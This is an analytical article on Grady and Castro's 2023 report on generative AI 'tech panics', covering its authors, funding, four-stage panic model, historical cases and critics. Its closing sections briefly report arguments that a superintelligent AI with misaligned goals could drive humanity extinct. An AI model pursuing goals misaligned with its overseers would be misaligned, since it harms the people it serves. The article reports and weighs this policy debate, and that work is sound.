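# "Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution" (2023): the report, its argument and the replies

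## Who wrote the report, and when

*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* is a policy report by Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with staff in Washington, London and Brussels, published it on 1 May 2023. It is about public fear of generative AI, meaning AI systems, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, that produce new text, images, sound or video from a user's prompt. Grady and Castro argue that much of this fear is a "tech panic", a wave of alarm that exceeds the real danger. They say such panics follow a predictable course in which fear rises, peaks, and fades as people get used to the technology. They trace this course through printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures, and argue that fear of generative AI is still rising. They therefore advise lawmakers to put off any new rule aimed directly at generative AI until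 the panic has passed.

Grady and Castro advise caution about regulation, but they do not ask for an exemption from existing law, and they accept that new laws may sometimes be necessary if they address actual harms. They also consider some worries legitimate (deepfakes, new cybersecurity threats, intellectual property). Most of the report is not about regulation. About nine of its 21 pages of text cover the history of books, records and films, and about two cover lessons for policymakers.

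### The authors and their institution

In 2023 Patrick Grady was a policy analyst at the Center, working on AI and content moderation with a focus on European regulation. He had master's degrees in philosophy and political science. In February he had published "ChatGPT Amendment Shows the EU Is Regulating by Outrage", and three days before the report came out he urged the EU to learn from Britain's lighter approach. His biography at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the Center's parent organization, also lists a symposium talk about tech panics on 1 March, so he was already working on the theme some weeks before that spring's most famous warning about AI. He later left to run the technology practice of a public affairs consultancy in Brussels, and has since returned as Head of European Tech at ITIF.

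Castro founded and directed the Center and was also a vice president of ITIF. He trained in foreign service and information security, and audited computer security at US federal agencies before joining ITIF in 2007. He became president of ITIF on 4 May 2026 (ITIF 2026), succeeding Robert Atkinson, who had founded the organization twenty years earlier.

ITIF is a nonprofit that calls itself nonpartisan. Its mission is to promote policies that "accelerate innovation and boost productivity". In its statement of first principles, ITIF calls innovation "almost always a force for good" and holds that public policy should nearly always lean toward spurring it. ITIF also warns there against regulation that gives in to "the passions of the day", a warning close to the thesis of the 2023 report.

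ITIF's money comes from corporations, foundations and individuals. Its *Our Supporters* page names those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, without the amounts. The version online in July 2026 includes Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, all of which build generative AI or sell the means to build it. The supporters in 2023 may have been different. *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023), a news story from 29 March that ITIF reproduces on its site, describes the Center as an industry group backed by Cisco, eBay and Google. A day later, Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) called it "a reliably pro-Big Tech think tank". The Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* (2020) records a grant to ITIF of $100,000 over two years for general support, partly to help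 it hire a fellow in cybersecurity and technology policy.

Google had an obvious interest in rules on generative AI coming late, and the report names no donors, though its last page describes ITIF as a nonprofit and nonpartisan think tank. But the 2026 list also includes Universal Music, Disney and the Motion Picture Association, whose members own the kind of work that generative AI imitates and might well want some rules. Grady and Castro themselves treat money as grounds for suspicion, saying that many alarmists exaggerate because alarm attracts funding. If funding is grounds for suspicion, that applies to ITIF too. It is a reason to check the evidence closely, but it can't settle whether the evidence is any good.

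### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within two months it reportedly had 100 million users. Reuters covered that figure, which came from an analyst's note, in February 2023 under a headline about the fastest-growing user base on record. Grady and Castro cite the story to support their claim that ChatGPT had become the most popular consumer product in history, but a growth record doesn't establish that. The error is small, but ChatGPT's popularity matters to their account because they think the panic grew as more people used the tool.

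In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) write that press coverage changed that February, after Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* published a column about his long and unsettling conversation with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. By their account, reporters had until then mostly debated copyright in AI-generated images and cheating by students. Afterwards, the idea that AI might kill everyone moved from the tabloids into the mainstream.

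Then, in late March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reports an early count of more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. Grady and Castro, writing about a month later, give a figure above 25,000.

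The letter called for regulation as well as the six-month halt that got the headlines. According to Fortune (2023), it asked for new authorities to oversee advanced AI and the large data centers that train it, methods for marking AI-generated content, liability for harm that AI causes, and more public money for safety research. Most of these requests would have required new rules of roughly the sort that Grady and Castro wanted governments to postpone.

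Behind the letter was a worry about existential risk from AI, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Until then, mainly specialists had held this worry. It differs from the fear that chatbots will spread falsehoods or take jobs, though the word "panic" can easily obscure the difference. The best-known statement of the worry came on 30 May, four weeks after the report, when the Center for AI Safety issued a single sentence on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. The signatories included the chief executive of OpenAI, as Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*.

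At the end of March, Italy became the first Western country to ban ChatGPT when its data protection authority blocked it temporarily. Grady and Castro present the ban as a sign that panic had reached regulators, and they note that Italy's own government called it unnecessary. But the BBC story they cite gives privacy as the reason in its headline. It is fairly ordinary for a privacy regulator to act on privacy concerns, so the ban is a weak example of hysteria, even if it was the wrong remedy.

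Meanwhile, in Brussels, members of the European Parliament were amending the draft AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which the EU adopted in 2024. The European Commission had based the draft on how AI systems are used, so a system for employment or education could count as high-risk whatever technique it relied on. The amendments would have classed systems that generate text as high-risk regardless of how they were used. Grady and Castro object that this abandons the logic of the original bill, and that the Commission's impact assessment had not covered generative AI. Their objection is about how to draft a law, so it doesn't depend on whether there was a panic.

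### An older line

ITIF's position predates ChatGPT. In June 2015, prompted by public warnings from Musk and Bill Gates, it held an event titled *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* That September, Castro and a colleague, Alan McQuinn, published the "privacy panic cycle", the source of the 2023 report's four-stage model.

The report's closest precursor is Atkinson's paper for ITIF, *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths* (2016), which set out to debunk five beliefs about AI: that it will destroy most jobs, make people stupid, end privacy, enable bias and abuse, and eventually exterminate humanity. Seven years later, Grady and Castro open their report with nearly the same fears in the same order: "AI doomsayers" foresee lost jobs, duller minds, vanishing privacy, manipulation by algorithms and, in some cases, an end to the human race. Their first footnote cites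 Atkinson.

Atkinson argued that AI systems are tools, "no different than shovels or tractors". He also argued that slower development of AI would mean slower growth in incomes and less progress in health care and the environment, so fear does damage if it leads governments to hold the technology back. Someone can reject the first argument and still accept the second. But in 2016 Atkinson had in mind examples like speech recognition on a phone, and the list of myths was almost unchanged in 2023, although the technology had changed a great deal.

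By the spring of 2023 the Center was issuing this message every few weeks. In February Castro published ten principles for regulating AI without harming innovation, which he discussed that spring in *No to the AI Pause*, an interview in the economics newsletter Faster, Please! On 29 March the Center answered the pause letter with a statement that called for accelerating AI. In *The Sky Is Not Falling*, Castro wrote that the signatories had "no evidence" that large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) pose an unprecedented existential risk, and that a pause would give China an advantage. He argued that the danger for most people was that AI would arrive too slowly to improve health care or prevent accidents.

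Two weeks later the US Department of Commerce asked for public comment on AI. The Center's Hodan Omaar replied in a statement included in ITIF's *AI Rules Take Center Stage Amid Growing ChatGPT Concerns* (2023). She argued that no internal review can predict every pitfall, so governments should hold companies strictly accountable for monitoring their algorithms instead of imposing new regulations on them. The May report gives the Center's constructive alternative less space than one might expect.

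The May report reuses some of this material directly. "The Sky Is Not Falling" returns as the heading of its first lesson for policymakers, and the Center, which had rejected a pause on AI, now asked lawmakers to "hit pause" on legislation. The advice therefore came before the historical study. This doesn't make the history wrong, but it means a reader learns very little from the report's opposition to new rules, since ITIF would almost certainly have opposed them anyway. Any reason to change one's mind has to come from the historical cases.

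Castro has since held the same position, with some change of emphasis. In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), he dismissed proposals to outlaw superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as speculation, but recommended incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill for such a ban in September 2026, Castro called the idea "a profound mistake" in ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026). In an article later that month, which ITIF's biography of him summarizes, he still maintained that claims of an imminent existential threat lack a clear empirical basis, but he granted that AI presents real risks and called for serious investment in security and testing, which was much more than the 2023 statement had conceded.

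### Reception

The Center launched the report with an ITIF press release, *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”*, which takes its title from the report's term for the peak of fear. The release opens more bluntly than the report. In it, the Center calls on policymakers to "hold off regulating generative AI", and only further down limits this to new rules that directly target the technology. Grady also complained in the release that misinformation about the tools was distracting from real risks.

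There is little record of the report after that. On 9 January 2024 the Genetic Literacy Project, a website that mostly covers genetics and biotechnology, republished an excerpt as *Tech Panic Cycle*. The excerpt includes the diagram of the cycle and the passage in which the "tech apocalypse never arrives", but omits the advice on regulation.

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley quoted the report with approval in May 2024, but only its remark that journalists' coverage of a panic becomes "a game of one-upmanship". They did not discuss its four-stage cycle in that passage. They are also allies more than independent judges. Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, had been writing about "technopanics" since at least 2013, and Barkley directed public policy at the Abundance Institute. Even so, they caution more prominently than Grady and Castro do that calling a reaction a technopanic does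 not imply that the technology is harmless.

Critics seem not to have answered the report by name. The relevant replies mostly address the kind of argument it makes, and at least one predates it. Silicon Flatirons' *Generative AI Roundtable* (2024) records a discussion on 20 April 2023 in which a participant said that people who take generative AI too seriously will have wasted some time. Those who take it too lightly, the participant said, will have to catch up with regulation later, as governments were still doing with the social web, and that is expensive. This surely understates the harm of taking it too seriously, since bad rules can do more than waste time, as Atkinson had already argued at length. But the comparison is useful, because a record of past false alarms shows lawmakers how often early worry proves mistaken, but not how much harm each kind of mistake does.

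Grady and Castro complain that talk of doom crowds out present harms. A second reply, *Safeguarding AI*, published by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights in June 2023, also puts present harms first, listing disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks and violations of privacy. It draws the opposite conclusion about timing, arguing that governments should begin regulating those harms at once, partly because doing so is the best preparation for any existential risk that comes later.

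## The four-stage model and its historical cases

Grady and Castro draw the tech panic cycle as a curve of public fear over time. They divide it into four stages, and each of the first three ends at a named turning point.

In the first stage, Trusting Beginnings, inventors are still working out what the technology can do, and fear is low because few people outside the field have heard of it. Then "alarmists" learn about it and, because nobody has misused it yet, warn of imagined harms. Grady and Castro's example is a claim, which they attribute to the digital rights group Access Now, that Microsoft had trained an unreleased speech generator by secretly listening to Teams calls. The training data was actually a public collection of recordings. Most people know too little at this stage to judge such claims, and when the public and the press start accepting them, the technology has reached the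 point of panic.

In the next stage, Rising Panic, politicians repeat the fears in hearings, speeches and draft laws, which makes the fears respectable. Established industries that feel threatened often lead the opposition, and journalists join in because alarming stories attract readers. Milder claims stop getting attention until only the most outrageous remain and fear reaches its peak, the height of hysteria.

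The Deflating Fears stage begins when the public adopts the technology. By then, on this account, many of the fears have clearly failed to come true. A scandal or a new feature may still cause a "micropanic", but people are harder to frighten. The stage ends at the point of practicality, when society has absorbed the technology and no longer believes the warnings. In the last stage, Moving On, people ridicule the old fears, sometimes including fears they raised themselves, and the alarmists turn to something newer.

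Grady and Castro name four forces behind every such panic. The first is elitism. New tools let ordinary people make and enjoy things that an elite used to control, and the elite objects. Victorian critics complained that penny dreadfuls, cheap serials with working-class heroes, demoralized the working class. The other forces are legacy industries with income to lose, "antitech crusaders" who need a danger in order to sell books or raise money, and news media. Oddly, legacy industries get no section of their own, although they account for much of the opposition in the historical cases. All four forces help explain people's motives for speaking up, but a musician with a job to lose may also know best whether jobs are disappearing.

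### From privacy panics to tech panics

The stages, the turning points and the curve come from Castro and McQuinn's 2015 report on the "privacy panic cycle". ITIF presented the cycle as a counterpart to the "hype cycle", the research firm Gartner's account of how marketing inflates expectations of new technology. The general idea predates the report. A 2011 post on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, *Techno panic cycles and how the latest privacy scare fits in*, listed a series of such panics, with online tracking among the latest.

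ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015) attributes the alarm to "privacy fundamentalists", a term from the privacy researcher Alan Westin, and places the point of panic at the moment they raise it. The 2023 version places it a little later, when the public believes the people raising the alarm, and allows the alarm to be about anything. It also replaces the earlier cases of photography, the transistor and RFID (radio tags that identify objects) with books, records and films.

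Widening the model from privacy to every kind of fear is a bigger step than it looks, because getting used to a technology can ease worries about privacy but doesn't restore lost wages. Attitudes to privacy shift, so a camera that seemed intrusive in one decade may bother nobody in the next.

The model also lost the little measurement it had. Castro's slides for the 2015 launch included a count of articles on RFID and privacy for each two-year period from 2000 to 2015. This crude measure tracked attention more than fear, but it could have contradicted the model. A few months later, ITIF's *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* (2016) used opinion polls instead. In a 2005 survey, 15 percent of respondents accepted cameras at work to catch thieves; in the Pew survey, 54 percent did. In 2004, 52 percent worried about how much information supermarkets collected, while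 in the Pew survey 32 percent found the loyalty-card bargain unacceptable.

ITIF acknowledged that the surveys used different methods. The supermarket questions also asked about different things, since a shopper can worry about the data and still want the discount. But ITIF also predicted that a repeat of the survey in a few years would find less concern about newer products such as smart thermostats. The 2023 report contains no comparable prediction for its historical cases.

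### Recorded sound

Of the three cases, recorded sound is the most useful test, because people feared for their jobs as well as their morals. Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877. According to Grady and Castro, *The New York Times* warned the next year that nobody would dare speak freely at home near one, and proposed dealing with Edison using "a hemp rope". This reads at least partly as a joke. Early recordings were too poor to threaten live music, so fear stayed low.

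Then recording improved, and some performers began to earn their whole income from it. Grady and Castro place the point of panic here. Their main example is the composer John Philip Sousa, whose essay on the menace of mechanical music appeared in 1906, though they date it to 1908. Sousa predicted that singing would stop being "a fine accomplishment" and that machines would spoil romance and even the march to war. He also asked whether companies that copied a composer's work "a thousandfold" were violating the composer's rights, which Grady and Castro accept was a legitimate question.

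Sound came to the cinema in 1927. In 1930 the American Federation of Musicians unsuccessfully asked the Federal Radio Commission to limit the playing of records on air. The jukebox followed around 1932. James Petrillo, who led the union, said that a musician who makes a recording is building the machine that destroys him. Records had also helped to spread jazz, which newspapers of the time blamed for delinquency, suicide and murder. A physician in Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Grady and Castro say this outcry fueled a race panic about Black music, and they treat it as the height of hysteria.

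A study of 796 American radio stations found that by 1942 recordings filled 55.9 percent of the airtime for music. That year the union banned its members from recording. The public had little sympathy, and in one poll 73 percent wanted legal action against the union. After a hearing before a Senate committee, the union agreed to wind down the ban in return for royalties for its members. Grady and Castro write that fears then deflated and society moved on.

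These dates don't fit the curve very well. The jazz headlines that mark the peak run from 1922 to 1927, but the union's complaint and the jukebox, which belong to the earlier rise, came later. The recording ban, the most drastic step anyone took, came fifteen years after the last of those headlines. This looks more like two separate disputes: a moral scare about jazz, which faded, and a conflict over work, which got worse until the union won payment.

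Grady and Castro say that by 1942 the fear about work was "clearly unfounded" because recordings had not replaced live shows, but they don't give employment figures, which would largely settle the question. Musicians also worked in cinemas and at radio stations, and the sentence just before this claim gives the 55.9 percent figure. A station that plays records for more than half its music hours needs fewer players than one that fills those hours with live music. The figure doesn't prove that anyone lost a job, since records may have filled hours for which no station would have hired a band. Grady and Castro do point out that live music in the United States now earns far more than it did in the 1970s, but that growth came too late to help cinema musicians in 1930.

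The poll doesn't settle it either. It shows that people were annoyed with the union, but they could have been just as annoyed if every musician in the country had been out of work. The royalties suggest a real loss that the two sides bargained over, though a union able to stop recording might have won money even if its members had lost nothing. Either way, this fear ended with a payment, so it is poor evidence that fears end because people get used to a technology.

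### Books and film

The case of printed books covers about five centuries. Grady and Castro place Gutenberg's invention in the 14th century, but it dates from the 15th. They put the point of panic around 1817, when the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge complained about "the multitude of books", and the height of hysteria between 1863 and 1897, when newspapers blamed novels for suicides and runaway boys. Counted from the 15th century, the Trusting Beginnings stage lasts more than 350 years. That is too long, because worry about "reading mania" followed the rise of the novel in the 18th century, as the psychologist Amy Orben notes in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020).

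Grady and Castro also make some smaller mistakes. They quote an early 19th-century author named Sinclair Hamilton, but their endnote suggests that this is the name of a library collection. For two newspaper articles, the year in the text differs from the year in the notes. These mistakes don't damage the argument much, but they suggest that Grady and Castro gathered the clippings in a hurry.

The errors matter more in the case of film. By 1910 about 26 million Americans a week were going to nickelodeons, small theaters that charged five cents, and critics said that films taught crime and corrupted the young. Grady and Castro write in their introduction that past policymakers, unlike today's, "were unlikely to do much to regulate and restrict these technologies". Their film section contradicts this. It includes a Danish minister's instructions to police chiefs in 1907, a French edict of 1921,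 British censorship rules that grew from two in 1913 to seven by 1926, and local bans on the gangster film *Scarface*. In the 1980s the British Parliament made it illegal to supply videos the censors had not approved.

The film historian Richard Maltby describes American film censorship in *The Production Code and the Hays Office*. Chicago introduced film censorship in 1907, the Supreme Court held state censorship constitutional in 1915, and seven states eventually practiced it. Studios made more than 60 percent of their domestic sales in places with official censors. Film therefore became mass entertainment under heavy regulation, which counts against the view that rules made in a panic will cripple a technology. But much of that censorship looks foolish now, and Grady and Castro could have used it to show that frightened people write bad rules.

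"Tech Panics" also cites the Motion Picture Production Code, which required films to uphold "Christian values", as an example of politicians regulating content. But Maltby shows that the film industry's trade association adopted the code itself in 1930, partly to hold off outside censorship.

Grady and Castro's most serious mistake is to cite Henry James Forman's book *Our Movie Made Children* as evidence that fear of motion pictures was receding, as their model predicts. They date the book to 1935 in the text and 1933 in the notes. In the passage they quote, Forman calls motion pictures a necessary invention with great potential for good, but he also says that films at their worst can do the opposite.

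Maltby reads Forman's book as part of the alarm, calling it a sensationalized digest of the Payne Fund Studies, a five-year research program on children and film. The researchers had found that films mainly reinforced familiar values and that a film's effect depended on the viewer's age and social situation. But Forman reproduced the most lurid confessions of crime and "sex delinquency" from autobiographies one researcher had collected. By the end of 1932 nearly forty religious and educational organizations had called for federal regulation of the industry, and the studies gave their demands scientific weight.

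So the book belongs near the peak of the curve, and that peak came later than Grady and Castro's date of the 1920s. In 1934, a writer in the *International Review of Educational Cinematography* observed that after three years of the Production Code, criticism of the moral tone of films "has not materially abated". That year, Catholic bishops started a boycott campaign, and in July the industry agreed to enforce its code in full.

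Herbert Samuel is a better example for Grady and Castro. As Britain's home secretary in 1916, he blamed films for much of the rise in juvenile delinquency. In 1932, as home secretary again, he told Parliament that cinema probably prevented more crime than it caused. The model predicts this change of mind. But British censors had been at work for almost two decades by then, so it is hard to tell how much his view changed because he had got used to cinema and how much because films had changed.

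Maltby does support part of Grady and Castro's account. He too finds a moral panic, which he traces to the economic collapse of the Depression, and he says the fiercest critics judged films by their advertising more often than by their content. He also thinks anxiety about class lay behind the concern for children, which fits the report's claims about elitism.

### When is alarm justified?

A more basic problem than the dating is that the model has no measure of fear. The evidence for each stage is mostly a set of alarming quotations, and anyone who searches newspaper archives for them will probably find some in every decade. Grady and Castro don't show that people were more afraid of novels in 1884 than in 1850. They also give no test for identifying the turning points, and an observer can recognize a peak only after fear has started to fall. They were making a judgment when they placed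 generative AI in the Rising Panic stage in May 2023, and someone who judged differently would have had no way to settle the matter.

All three historical cases also end well, and the report includes no case in which the warnings proved right. The model's last stage almost guarantees this, because it is the stage in which the apocalypse "never arrives". A technology that did the feared damage could not complete the cycle, so it would not count against the model.

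The word "panic" is also ambiguous. For Orben, a technology panic is a time of intense worry about a technology across the population, whether or not the worry is justified. For Grady and Castro, a tech panic is fear that exceeds the danger. Identifying one while it is happening therefore requires knowing how big the danger is, which is usually what people are arguing about.

There is some evidence that familiarity calms people. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a 2023 psychology study, found that personal experience with a new technology reduces the belief that it corrupts the young. The psychologists added that this does not necessarily allay fears about a particular technology. If using a technology makes people less afraid of it whether or not it is safe, a decline in fear is weak evidence that the fear was unfounded.

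Adam Thierer, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, raised a related objection to the original model. He broadly agreed with Castro and McQuinn and spoke at their launch. But in Technology Liberation Front's *New ITIF Study on “Privacy Panics”* (2015), he wrote that they had avoided the question of which privacy harm would be serious enough to panic over. He thought something must surely deserve special concern, "perhaps even a little bit of panic", and included himself among those who had done too little to say what. He also quoted a definition of threat inflation as an attempt to create concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify". By that definition, someone has to do the analysis before calling a concern inflated, and a curve of past fears does not provide it.

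According to ITIF, Castro argued at the launch that policymakers should step in when there is clear harm, and that privacy groups should focus on realized harms rather than anticipated ones. This gives regulators a rule for when to act, but the rule does not help with harms that would be very large or hard to reverse once they occurred.

In the 2023 report's lessons for policymakers, Grady and Castro concede that fears which never came true may still have been about real risks, because "society and markets often adapted to mitigate risks". This is sensible, but it weakens much of the historical account that precedes it. If people adapted, some of the warnings were about real risks, and the warnings may be part of why people adapted. They also say that worries about age ratings for films had merit.

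Tim Henwood had made this point against the original model in *Panic in Privacy City* (2015), on the blog of New Zealand's privacy regulator. He argued that Castro and McQuinn ignored the effect of warnings: companies learn from each privacy scare where the dangers lie, and so make later products safer. One of his examples was the then-recent hacking of a Jeep by researchers, after years of ignored security warnings. Henwood doesn't measure this effect either, and some scares surely teach nobody anything. But his explanation fits a harmless outcome as well as theirs does.

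He also records that Castro and McQuinn had placed drones and wearable devices on the rising part of their curve. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, a 2026 paper, counts both among technologies that gained acceptance after a privacy panic. If so, the model predicted public attitudes correctly, but that doesn't show whether people kept their privacy.

### Orben's cycle

Orben's account also has four stages, but they follow politicians and scientists more than the public mood. First, a society becomes worried about a new technology, usually on behalf of children. Second, politicians gain attention by sharing the worry and hand the search for a solution to scientists. Third, the scientists start again with the same basic questions because they lack a theory that carries over from earlier technologies. Fourth, their results come too slowly to guide policy, and the cycle restarts when a newer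 technology arrives before they have settled those questions.

Orben's examples support much of what Grady and Castro say about exaggeration. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and compared their habit to that of a chronic alcoholic. Orben remarks that many parents today would be delighted if their children listened to radio dramas.

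The two accounts differ most over why fear declines. Grady and Castro say it declines because people use the technology and discover that the alarmists had misled them. Orben finds that evidence settled none of the earlier disputes she reviews, and that a panic most often subsides because something newer takes its place. Grady and Castro partly agree, writing that new panics crowd out the old. One of their own clippings fits her explanation better than theirs. By the early 1950s, a newspaper's worry about children's reading was that they couldn't read, and it blamed films, television and radio. Orben relies on historical reviews, so, like Grady and Castro, she has no measurements of how fear rose and fell. Most of her cases concern children and media, so they may not apply to other kinds of danger.

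Under Orben's explanation, a panic can end because attention has moved elsewhere, so lawmakers who wait for it to end won't learn from that whether the technology is harmful. She draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are plain, society has built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. She thinks banning technologies until someone proves them safe would be extreme and would probably block useful ones. She prefers early decisions that governments monitor and can correct, perhaps with the help of a "science court" of experts who recommend policy before the evidence is complete. In a later paper, described in *Harmful effects of digital tech* from St John's College, Cambridge, she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University propose requiring less evidence to start testing a remedy when a company obstructs independent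 research and won't disclose its own safety tests.

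## How the report answers fears of AI, including extinction

Besides arguing from history, Grady and Castro answer critics of AI directly. They correct false claims, question motives, describe what the technology is, and reject the comparison between AI and nuclear war. Most of this concerns chatbots and jobs. They give human extinction only a few sentences, although it was the worry behind the pause letter.

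### Answers to the critics

Some of the report's corrections are right. In March 2023 Vice claimed in a headline that GPT would affect the jobs of 80 percent of American workers. Grady and Castro point out that the researchers had estimated only that about 80 percent of workers could see at least 10 percent of their tasks affected. The two also correct Senator Christopher Murphy, who claimed that ChatGPT "decided to teach itself" advanced chemistry. ChatGPT can't decide to teach itself anything, but Murphy was right that nobody had programmed the chemistry in. A language model learns patterns from its training text, and its developers often discover only afterwards what it can do.

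Grady and Castro's correction of the linguist Noam Chomsky is weaker. Chomsky had argued that chatbots don't understand syntax. His example, "John is too stubborn to talk to", means that other people can't get through to John, but he said a chatbot would take it to mean that John was unwilling to speak. Grady and Castro reply that ChatGPT "acknowledges both" readings, and they print its answer. But that answer explains only the shorter phrase "John is too stubborn", adding that stubbornness can make it hard for others to communicate with someone. Chomsky may well have been wrong about chatbots, but the answer doesn't address the full sentence he gave.

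Grady and Castro note that Elon Musk created a rival AI lab within a month of the pause letter, and they ask whether he signed it to slow down the competition. The question is fair, but a lab founded in 2023 can't explain Musk's earlier warning about AI. In 2014, he likened developing it to "summoning the demon," as Castro himself recalls in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, published in September 2026.

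The report's other target is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. According to the report, the nonprofit he set up received nearly $15 million from the funder Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2020. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answers a related suspicion, that AI companies talk about doom for profit. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The survey can't measure the danger, but it makes money an unlikely explanation for most of the worry.

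Grady and Castro also say that Yudkowsky predicted "the Singularity" by 2021, and they define the Singularity as the end of humanity at the arrival of superhuman machine intelligence. Their source, *The Singularity* (2010) by the philosopher David Chalmers, doesn't support this. Chalmers writes only that Yudkowsky in 1996 "predicts a singularity by 2021". He uses the term to mean an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, and he thinks that could bring a cure for all known diseases or an end to the human race. Chalmers adds in a footnote that Yudkowsky's article was by then marked "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the estimate. On his website, Yudkowsky disowns everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier. The date was still wrong, and it's reasonable to hold that against his early forecasting, but his mistake was about how fast AI would advance,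 not about when humanity would end.

Grady and Castro write that language models "parrot" the data they have seen, and that generative AI is "just a collection of code and data without emotions or consciousness". This counters the Google employee who said in 2022 that a chatbot had become sentient, but not the fear of extinction, which doesn't depend on consciousness. Six days before the report came out, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, wrote in Time that if superintelligence drove humanity extinct, it would probably be "because it turned competent, with goals misaligned with ours". Weiss-Blatt and colleagues list this essay among their examples of extreme rhetoric. Perhaps it is extreme, but a skeptic still has to rebut its claim about misaligned goals.

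The report gives its shortest reply to the comparison with nuclear war, made by Yudkowsky, who had also written that governments should be willing to bomb a "rogue data center". Grady and Castro say that the analogy will not prove valid, "at least not anytime soon", but give no reason. They add that even if it did, a pause would only let adversaries push ahead. That is an objection to a pause by one side, but in the passage that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky asks for immediate multinational agreements and treats force as a way to uphold them. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues make the better objection that he would accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

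Grady and Castro accept that cyberattacks and misinformation are real risks, but they think people exaggerate these too. When the head of a company that rates news sites compared ChatGPT to "A.I. agents contributing to disinformation", they replied that people might misuse the tool, but that no AI agents would produce disinformation themselves.

### "This Time Is Not Different"

Their more general answer is a lesson for policymakers under this title. They don't set it out formally, but the argument seems to be:

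1. Most past fears of new tools did not come true.
2. Fears of generative AI resemble those past fears.
3. Nothing about AI breaks the pattern.
4. So most fears of generative AI will probably not come true either.

Even if all of this is right, the conclusion is about *most* fears. One exception would be enough if the exception were extinction.

The report's one new example in this lesson is the bicycle. In the film *The Social Dilemma*, the technology critic Tristan Harris contrasted bicycles with social media algorithms, saying that nobody had been upset when bicycles showed up. Grady and Castro found that newspapers in the 1800s and early 1900s had accused bicycles of causing insanity and bodily ailments and of "deranging women". So Harris was wrong, and nobody can argue that AI must be dangerous because people complain about it but never complained about bicycles. But the example only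 removes one bad argument for thinking that AI is different. People complain about both harmless and harmful things, so we can't tell from the complaints which kind AI is.

### How often are alarms false?

Supporting the claim that most past fears did not come true requires a base rate, meaning how often something happens across a whole class of cases. Three histories and the example of the bicycle don't provide one. Alexander made this objection in a 2024 essay prompted by a comparison between fears of AI and old fears of coffee. People worried too little about tobacco, which killed a great many of them, and about lead in gasoline, which poisoned children. He argued that before using past panics as a reason for calm, people must show that panics are more common than cases in which people ignored real dangers. He doubted that anybody had done this and suspected that it might be impossible.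 He also admitted that his own side sometimes argues in the same way, for instance by recalling that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one.

Hansen and Tickner tried to count false alarms in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation of a health or environmental risk, and judged only four to be genuine false alarms: the US response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, and a corn blight. In about a third of the cases the danger was real, and in another third the evidence was too uncertain to say.

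This counts against the view that false alarms are the norm, but it isn't the base rate. Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if regulators had acted and scientists later had high confidence that the risk was absent. They set aside alarms that led to no regulation, such as the supposed links between coffee and pancreatic cancer and between the measles vaccine and autism. In ordinary speech those are false alarms, and they're much closer to what Grady and Castro have in mind. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings. But the agency's case studies were mostly chosen because they were ignored warnings, so neither the false alarms nor the ignored warnings are a representative sample.

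In 2025, a blogger who writes as algon33 argued that many of the old alarmists were right by their own standards. Machines did put textile workers out of work, books did make people value memorization less, and coffeehouses did become breeding grounds for revolution, as kings had feared. algon33 also mentions that people no longer sing together for entertainment as they once did, which is close to what Sousa had predicted about recorded music. Some of the examples are only assertions, such as the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, and algon33 concedes that the warnings were often vague and that most of the changes were worth it overall. Still, the fact that the public stopped minding the loss of amateur singing doesn't prove that the critics who minded it were wrong. This matters less for extinction, which would leave no later public to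 disagree about whether it was worth it.

### Systems that act

Some fears of AI resemble the old ones more than others. An artist in 2022 who worried that image generators would devalue human work was in much the same position as a cinema musician in 1930. The only link Grady and Castro offer between extinction and their creative-sector cases is a question in the pause letter about whether to develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They call this an echo of earlier panics, but people who feared the phonograph did not think it would outsmart them.

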